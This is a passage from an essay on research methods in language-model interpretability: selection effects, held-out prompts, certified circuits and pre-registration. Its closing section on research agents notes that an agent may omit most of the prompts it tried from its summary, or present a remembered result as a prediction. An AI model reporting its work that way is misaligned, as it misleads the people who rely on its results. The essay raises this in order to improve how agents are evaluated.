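For exam questions, $L$ is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and the corrupted prompt replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" If $L$ is 3 for the full model and 1 for the corrupted prompt, a circuit scores 0.6 whether its $L$ is 2.2 or overshoots to 3.8.

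On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 5,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 386,713 connections (1.3%) averaged about 0.6. Circuits traced on the query alone needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

Wu and Barez score the winner on the same query they used to choose it and don't retest it on a new paraphrase. They also show that the score rises with the number of paraphrases, which is expected because adding candidates can never lower the maximum.

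The 0.6 accurately measures how close the chosen circuits come to the model on those queries. But selection is a problem for the claim that a circuit explains how the model reached its answer, because a circuit can match one number by accident, and trying ten circuits makes an accidental match more likely.

Wu and Barez have some evidence against this. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so ten tries alone can't produce 0.6 with 5,000 connections. But random circuits are a weak baseline. In the same experiment, when they replaced the paraphrases with random noise added to the original query's scores, they also found some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. Part of the gain may therefore come from trying ten variations on a nearly adequate circuit, however those variations are produced.

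Their better evidence uses a measure that played no part in the selection. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and at least one circuit scored above 0.8. For each prompt, they removed the gender-related features found in the best circuit and, separately, those found in the worst. Removing the best circuit's features reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit's. The score therefore tracks something useful about a circuit, at least on those prompts. They could find out how much of the 0.6 depends on the selection by keeping two paraphrases out of the search and measuring how closely the winning circuit matches the model on them.

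### Test data that the researcher never sees

A benchmark can run the final test for researchers. Mueller and colleagues divide the data for each main task in MIB into a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set. Researchers upload their circuits to a leaderboard, which scores them on the private test set.

For indirect object identification, the private set tests new wordings as well as new names. Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places among the four sets, with no overlap. For arithmetic, they put every pair of numbers into the same six templates and don't mention reserving any of the templates, so the private set probably tests new sums in familiar wordings.

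The amount of protection also varies. The private set for the simplest multiple-choice task has only 50 questions. The science questions come from ARC, a public dataset. The four sets together contain about as many questions as ARC does, so a determined participant could probably identify the private questions by elimination.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on this benchmark in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team discarded connections whose effect changed sign when they resampled the training prompts. The main score measures how far a method's circuits depart from the full model across nine circuit sizes, with 0 as a perfect match. On the private data, this team's circuits scored 0.01 for indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 for the simple multiple-choice task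 in Llama-3.1, where two standard methods scored 0.09 and 0.14. If the team had been free to choose which tasks to publish, it could have left out the multiple-choice result.

For tests that locate a variable in a single layer, Arad and colleagues report the average over layers alongside the result for the best layer. When they replaced Gemma-2's whole activation to change its answer, the success rate was 100% at the best layer and 61% on average. Reporting both numbers lets readers see how much the success rate depends on the choice of layer.

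### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee instead of a test on held-out prompts. Its procedure takes any method of finding circuits and reruns it on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, each made by deleting each prompt with probability $p$. The procedure includes a component or connection if, with high statistical confidence, the true share of runs that put it in the circuit is above a threshold $\tau$, and rules it out if the share of runs without it is above $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component or connection out of the final circuit.

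With 99.9% confidence, the included components would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

If someone changes $r$ prompts, a random subset omits all of them with probability $p^r$, and the change then has no effect. A component's vote share can therefore move by at most $1 - p^r$. A component with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least 0.5, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the circuit is safe against changes to any nine prompts.

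Anani and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small using 100 prompts per task, then tested them on 100 new prompts of the same kind and 100 with distracting material added. On ordinary indirect object prompts, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the model's connections to reach 100% accuracy, while the circuit from EAP-IG alone needed 30%. On a harder version with distractions, the certified circuit was right on 91% of prompts and the EAP-IG circuit on 85%.

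These comparisons favour the certified circuits. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p$ and reported the most accurate for each task and test set, so they chose the settings using results on the test prompts. They reported both methods at their best circuit size, but EAP-IG had no such settings to tune. With 100 prompts, the difference between 91% and 85% is six prompts. In their main image experiment, they ran the ordinary test on the same images they had used to find the circuits.

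The largest guarantees, which cover 42 to 59 changes, use $p = 0.99$. With 100 prompts, a subset then contains one prompt on average and about 37% of subsets are empty, so these guarantees depend on how the procedure treats an empty dataset.

Anani and colleagues prove that their circuits are stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset, which is weaker than their conclusion that the circuits provably reflect the concept and not the dataset's quirks. If all 100 prompts share a template, a component that responds to the template's wording will get nearly every vote. Switching to another template replaces all 100 prompts, which is more than even the largest guarantee covers. Certification therefore addresses the noise from sampling prompts, but a held-out test is still needed to check whether the circuit depends on the wording.

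### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate the first time it is used. If the researcher dislikes the result, revises the vector and tests it on the same prompts again, those prompts have become development data. Suppose the researcher in the 24-template design tries five revisions on the sealed templates and reports the best. If each revision has a true effect of 0.40 and the errors in the five estimates are independent, the reported effect will average about 0.60, which hides half of the shrinkage.

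Research on few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a handful of examples, had a similar problem. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out that earlier studies had used many additional labelled examples to choose prompts and other settings. When they restricted selection to the few examples, standard methods did slightly better than choosing at random and much worse than choosing with the additional examples. They concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated what models could learn from a few examples.

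In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) argues that natural-language prompts make this leakage worse because they can be reworded in unlimited ways. Silver reworded a prompt for planning problems until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten tasks, then reworded it to lower the score until the model solved 30%. Both final prompts look reasonable. The higher-scoring one asks the model to narrate a story, while the lower-scoring one asks for a step-by-step plan. A reviewer who saw only one of them couldn't tell how much it had been reworded.

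With ten tasks, much of that gap could be luck. If every wording had a true success rate of 50%, a researcher would need about 18 attempts on average to get a score of 80% or better, and about six to get 30% or worse. Silver doesn't say how many attempts it took. A reader would need that number to interpret either score, whether the cause was luck or wording.

The essay recommends tuning prompts on a separate validation set and reporting as much as possible about the tuning. It also passes on Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the final prompt and to publish the paraphrase's score beside the original's. This takes almost no effort and would show whether the exact wording matters, but a researcher who generates five paraphrases and reports only the one with the closest score reintroduces the selection effect.

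*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The researcher sends each question to a program, which computes the answer on both the development data and the held-out data. If the two answers agree to within a threshold, the program returns the development answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and counts this against a fixed budget. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier could truly beat 50%, repeated use of an ordinary held-out set produced a reported accuracy above 60%. With the paper's method, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

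The method needs thousands of held-out cases, because the added noise has to be small compared with the effect. With 12 held-out templates, the noise would hide a shift of 0.40 logits. An interpretability researcher who needs a second test would do better to write 12 more templates, which takes an afternoon.

### Errors that a held-out test cannot catch

If the same person writes all 24 templates, the sealed half shares that person's habits. For example, all 24 may be short statements that end just before an adjective. A random split makes the two halves comparable, but the held-out effect applies only to the kinds of sentence that person tends to write. Paraphrases from a single language model have the same weakness. To address this, the researcher can seal six of their own templates and six written by colleagues. A smaller effect on the researcher's sealed six than on the templates used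 for selection suggests selection, and a still smaller effect on the colleagues' six suggests that the effect depends on the researcher's style. With six templates in each group, only a large difference would be convincing.

Held-out prompts also can't reveal a confound present in both halves of the split. If a politeness vector also encodes sentence length, and longer sentences make " please" more likely, the vector will raise the " please" logit on held-out templates just as it did in development. The label "politeness" could therefore be wrong even if the effect doesn't shrink.

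One team in the competition trained a flexible function to find variables such as the continent a city is in. In Llama-3.1, replacing the value it found with another city's changed the answer as expected 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the standard method. But Arad and colleagues warn that a function this flexible may learn to work out the continent itself, even if the model doesn't represent it in that form. They call for more controls to show whether the model represents the continent this way or the function works it out. Testing on more held-out cities would not help, because a function that had learned to do this would work on new cities too. Training the same function on a model with random weights might help, because any success there would have to come from the function.

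## Registering the prompts and predictions in advance

A researcher who sets aside 12 new templates but doesn't commit to a prediction or an analysis can still decide what the results mean after seeing them. If the average shift is −0.3 logits instead of the expected +0.4, the researcher might conclude that the vector suppresses the concept, switch to other answer tokens, or report only the templates phrased as questions.

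Pre-registration commits the researcher to the prompts and predictions by having them publish a dated record of the hypotheses, materials and analysis before seeing any results. Readers can then compare the paper with that record. The researcher still needs held-out prompts, because a "prediction" about prompts they have already run doesn't test anything.

### The record in psychology

Medicine adopted registration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 36% of replications gave a significant result, compared with 97% of the original studies.

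*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone collects data. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median correlation of 0.36 among 900 effects from articles without pre-registration and 0.16 among 93 effects from pre-registered ones.

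Neither comparison proves that registration caused the difference, because researchers weren't randomly assigned to register. Those who register may study different questions, and many Registered Reports replicate findings that people already doubted. Besides removing the researcher's freedom to choose an analysis, the format guarantees publication, which keeps journals from favoring positive results.

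Vaccaro also cites *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) as support, but that study compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share of positive results or smaller effects among the pre-registered ones. It did find that their samples were typically larger. The case for Registered Reports is therefore stronger than the case for just posting a plan, as interpretability researchers have mostly done.

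### Vaccaro's template and the cost of another run

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents. It asks researchers to record:

- every prompt word for word, including system messages and worked examples
- the exact model version and sampling settings, and for an open model the checkpoint and any compression of its weights
- the rules for excluding or retrying refused and malformed responses
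- the outcome measure, the statistical test and how the result will decide the question
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs, and whether the results influenced the hypotheses.

The template allows researchers to change a design along the way if they write the rule for changing it in advance. For example, they could plan to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

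Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruiting more participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions a researcher can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but they fix the questions and the scoring. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and leave most choices open, and the same is true of logit experiments.

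This is a good reason to want a record of the search, but a researcher can still search first and then register the prompt that worked best. The template's check against this is the pilot disclosure, where a researcher can lie.

### A registration for one logit experiment

An experiment on a model's internals needs several more entries. The researcher has to specify the layer and token positions, how they built the vector and how strongly they will apply it, the exact answer tokens, the control vectors, and the predicted sign of the shift. Here is a short registration for an invented experiment on a steering vector for positive feeling:

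| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the vector makes the model favour positive over negative adjectives across wordings |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weight files identified by hash, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Vector | Average difference over 200 attached contrast pairs, matched for length and format; layer 14, every prompt token, strength 4 |
| Answer tokens | " good", " great", " excellent", " wonderful", " lovely" against " bad", " terrible", " awful", " horrible", " nasty"; if the tokenizer splits a word, drop it and its opposite |
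| Measure | Log of the positive words' total probability over the negative words' total, with the vector minus without |
| Prompts | 24 templates with 25 items each, which two colleagues will write from the attached instructions after the registration date and publish before the first run |
| Exclusions | A third person removes ungrammatical prompts before the first run; no exclusions afterwards |
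| Controls | 99 vectors built from the same pairs with signs flipped at random, scaled to the same length |
| Prediction | A positive average shift of at least 0.3 logits |
| Supports the claim | Average of at least 0.3, a 95% interval across templates that lies above 0, and no more than 4 controls that match or beat the vector |
| Counts against the claim | An interval that lies wholly below 0.3, or 5 or more controls that match or beat the vector |
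| Any other result | Inconclusive |
| Pilot runs | 14 templates, ten layers, four strengths and five sets of answer tokens; largest shift 1.1 logits |
| Exploratory | Differences between kinds of template; other layers |

With the spread assumed in earlier examples (0.5 logits between wordings and 1.5 between items), the average would have a standard error of about 0.12. If the true shift were 0.4, the measured average would reach 0.3 about 80% of the time.

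The entry stating which results would count against the claim is the easiest to leave out. Without that entry, a researcher who finds a shift of 0.05 can call it a weak trend in the predicted direction and keep the claim.

### Registered studies of model internals

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives a practical example of registration. It covers automated interpretability, in which one language model writes an explanation of an internal feature and another scores it. In one common test, the scorer sees text snippets with some tokens marked and answers whether those tokens fit the explanation.

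The layout of the snippets can reveal the answer. In stored tests of 500 random features from GPT-2 small, 91% of the snippets that activated the feature did so most strongly on the middle token. The rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 97.9%, averaged over the "yes" and "no" items, while the language models that read the explanations scored 83.8%. The stored tests don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from code and had to infer which version of it to use. If the marks on the "no" items were in random positions, the rule would score 88.0%.

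Chen wrote decision rules for a series of follow-up questions before running the analyses:

| Question | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the middle-token rule also work on stored tests for a Gemma model? | Yes if it scores above 60% | No: 55.2% |
| Does cutting new text at random points remove the position cue? | Yes if guessing from position alone correlates with activation by 0.05 or less | Yes: 0.003 |
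| Does the cue change which features score well? | Yes if scores on the stored snippets track the layout more closely than they track scores on new text | Not shown: correlations of 0.51 and 0.73 |
| Does a scorer trained on the stored snippets rely on a shortcut? | Yes if it keeps half its score with a blank explanation and loses half on new text | Not shown: it kept 12% and lost 63% |
| Does the cue change which explanation looks best? | Yes if the best explanation differs for at least 25% of features, beyond the disagreement within each set | Not shown: it differed for 27%, but halves of the same set disagreed about as often |

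The last three outcomes made the paper's findings less dramatic, and Chen reported them anyway. But "not shown" is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. When Chen later tested the rule for the third question on artificial rankings, it detected harm every time only if the layout made up at least 70% of the mixture, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The rule for the trained scorer turned out to be a poor test, because the scorer had never seen a blank explanation in training and its failure with one is weak evidence of how it normally works. A version trained without any explanations reached 83% of the full scorer's result, which suggests that the snippets alone could produce most of the score. Chen kept the registered verdict and reported this comparison alongside it.

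Chen also lists the unregistered analyses, the changes to the plan and a planned comparison that was never run. The registrations are due for release when the paper is published, so readers of the October preprint cannot yet check the registration dates.

The closest match to the model registration is *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, by Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026). They studied calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest correctly, and measured the logit difference between the two signs at that point. For each of five models, they chose layers and a direction using one batch of cases, then registered six predictions with numerical pass marks before scoring new cases. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed.

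One of the more informative predictions Agarwal and colleagues registered was that steering would fail in Phi-4, reversing the sign in no more than 10% of errors. It reversed the sign in 4.1%. In Gemma, four of the five scored predictions failed, which they attribute to having registered layers 55 and 58 when the new data pointed to 58 and 60. They kept the failures on the scorecard but called them near-misses, although in one of them the results at layers 58 and 60 were the opposite of what they had predicted.

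The total of 23 needs some adjustment because it includes a steering test on Llama that Agarwal and colleagues added later and label exploratory. Another Llama prediction was easy to pass, because it required only that removing the direction lower the written sign's lead, and lower it further at higher doses. The direction is the difference between the two signs' output vectors, so removing it from layers that push the written sign up should lower the lead almost by arithmetic. For Gemma, the paper's main text describes layers 58 and 60 as fixed using the earlier data, but its registration appendix says they were identified from the new cases. Readers can notice this inconsistency because they can compare the paper with its registration.

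There seems to be no count of registered interpretability studies. *TypedCSIP* (2026) describes the practice as still uncommon in language-processing research, and most of the interpretability examples, including Mahale's grid of circuit searches, date from 2026. Several report failures prominently:

- *Not One Belief* (2026) registered two hypotheses about how a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, would compare with the model's stated confidence. Both failed.
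- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the reverse of its prediction about the geometry of features in Gemma.
- *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), on why merging models can ruin them, lists 14 predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

These failures are encouraging, but researchers who choose to register may be more willing to publish failures, so the examples have the same weakness as the comparisons in psychology.

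### Results known before the registration

A forward pass takes seconds, so a researcher can see the result before registering a prediction of it. Two successful predictions in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) first appear in the project's repository in the same commit as their results. The paper acknowledges that the repository therefore can't show which came first.

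Researchers can at least prove when a plan existed. One way is to record a dated hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relied on hashes and dates in its own project records, but researchers control those dates, just as they control the date on a git commit. For *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), two outside authorities timestamped the hash, so the date did not depend on the project's own records. A public registry also provides an independent date.

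A timestamp cannot prove that nobody ran the experiment before registering it. *Luck Is Not Skill* discloses that its researchers had seen results from the test pool in earlier checks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discloses two early trials and excludes all 99 results for the model pairs used in them from its headline figures. Excluding these results is better than only disclosing the trials, but readers still have to trust that there were no others.

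The test is safer if it depends on something that doesn't exist yet. In the model registration, colleagues write the prompts after the registration date. Researchers can also draw prompts at random from a large pool, using a seed that nobody knows in advance. *TypedCSIP* derives its random seeds from the hash of the registered file, which prevents the researcher from picking favourable seeds directly. But when a run takes seconds, the researcher could change a comma in the file, get a new seed, check the result and repeat. With a standard error of 0.12 logits, the best of 20 independent draws would overstate the effect by about 0.22. Taking the seed from a number that someone else publishes later, such as a lottery draw on a date named in the registration, would prevent this.

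A fair draw only prevents the researcher from choosing a favourable subset of the pool. If the researcher has already run the whole pool and tuned the vector on it, every draw will consist of prompts used in the tuning. Someone else should therefore write the pool and keep it private until the registration is public.

### Exploration, replication and bad measures

Many discoveries come from exploring without a hypothesis. After the predictions in *Not One Belief* failed, the researchers noticed that their measures were responding to different parts of the user's message, which became the paper's subject. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that researchers still debate whether registration suits exploratory work on language. Vaccaro proposes allowing exploration, labeling it, and registering a follow-up for anything surprising. That seems right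 for interpretability, because registration becomes useful once there is a definite claim to test, and researchers often can't choose a sensible layer or token until they have looked.

Open weights allow another check, because anyone can test a published vector on fresh prompts. Vaccaro objects that sharing code makes only the reported analysis reproducible and leaves busy reviewers and readers to check the alternatives. But when someone does check, an independent test on prompts the original researcher never saw can be better evidence than a registration, because it doesn't depend on anyone's word about what they ran beforehand.

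Registration is also useful in replications, because a replicator who expects a failure has as much freedom to choose prompts as the original researcher had. If both sides register the prompts, the predicted sign and the threshold before the test, neither can easily explain away the result. In the dispute over injected concepts, the groups would then have had to agree on control questions before seeing the answers.

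Registration does not improve a bad measure. The politeness vector that also encodes sentence length can pass a registered test as well as a held-out one. A registration can include a check that the measure detects a known effect. Such a check would have shown earlier how insensitive Chen's rule for harm was. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* adds an audit to confirm that the experimental change physically took place. A steering experiment can likewise confirm that the activations changed at the registered layer.

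### Research agents and their logs

AI agents can now run these experiments and may try many prompts that no person sees. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six earlier analyses, 20 prompts for each task, and tools such as the logit lens and activation patching. To work out what each component does, the agent proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts to test them and revised its hypotheses. On the indirect object task, for instance, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to see whether a component responded only to giving.

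The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but each final answer contained only a short description and a summary of the key evidence. Haklay and colleagues scored these answers against published explanations and point out that this method doesn't assess how the agent reached them. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the supporting prompt was the only one the agent tried or one of ten.

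This problem is easier to fix when an agent runs the experiment than when a person does. A separate program carries out the agent's tool calls, so it can log every prompt and result, including those the agent leaves out of its summary. It can also withhold the test prompts until the agent has submitted its prediction.

The log has to cover every run, though. Haklay and colleagues had an agent group each circuit's components 15 times, and scored how interchangeable the components in each group were on a scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30, above the 0.16 for human researchers' published grouping. Someone who kept only the best run could publish its complete log and still give the false impression that the agent usually beats human researchers. Haklay and colleagues report both the average and the best score.

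An agent may also present a result it remembers as a prediction. When asked, Claude could list the attention heads in the indirect object circuit and their roles without running anything, yet during its analysis it never mentioned recognising the task. A registered prediction about a famous circuit is therefore weak evidence of an agent's skill.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a Claude agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction. It registered each study that used a model before the first model call, with two disclosed exceptions. A model from another company reviewed the reports, and the project archived the reviews, including those that refused approval. Registration held the agent to a plan, but its judgements were not blind because it knew the hypotheses. It also wrote the scoring rubrics, and no human checked the ratings.

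In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to build shared records that outsiders can check. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third that showed both were partly right. They propose a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results, which researchers would use to develop guidelines. Under one of their draft guidelines, researchers would avoid cherry-picking by testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting the negative cases.

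They also propose automated audits that trace a claim back to its evidence and check, among other things, whether researchers registered a hypothesis or added it afterwards. The platform is still a proposal and has no users, and an audit can only use the records that researchers keep. If a paper contains only its final prompts, an auditor can't check this. With a registration and a complete log, the auditor could count how many prompts the researcher or agent tried before registering, and check whether the published result came from the registered prompts.
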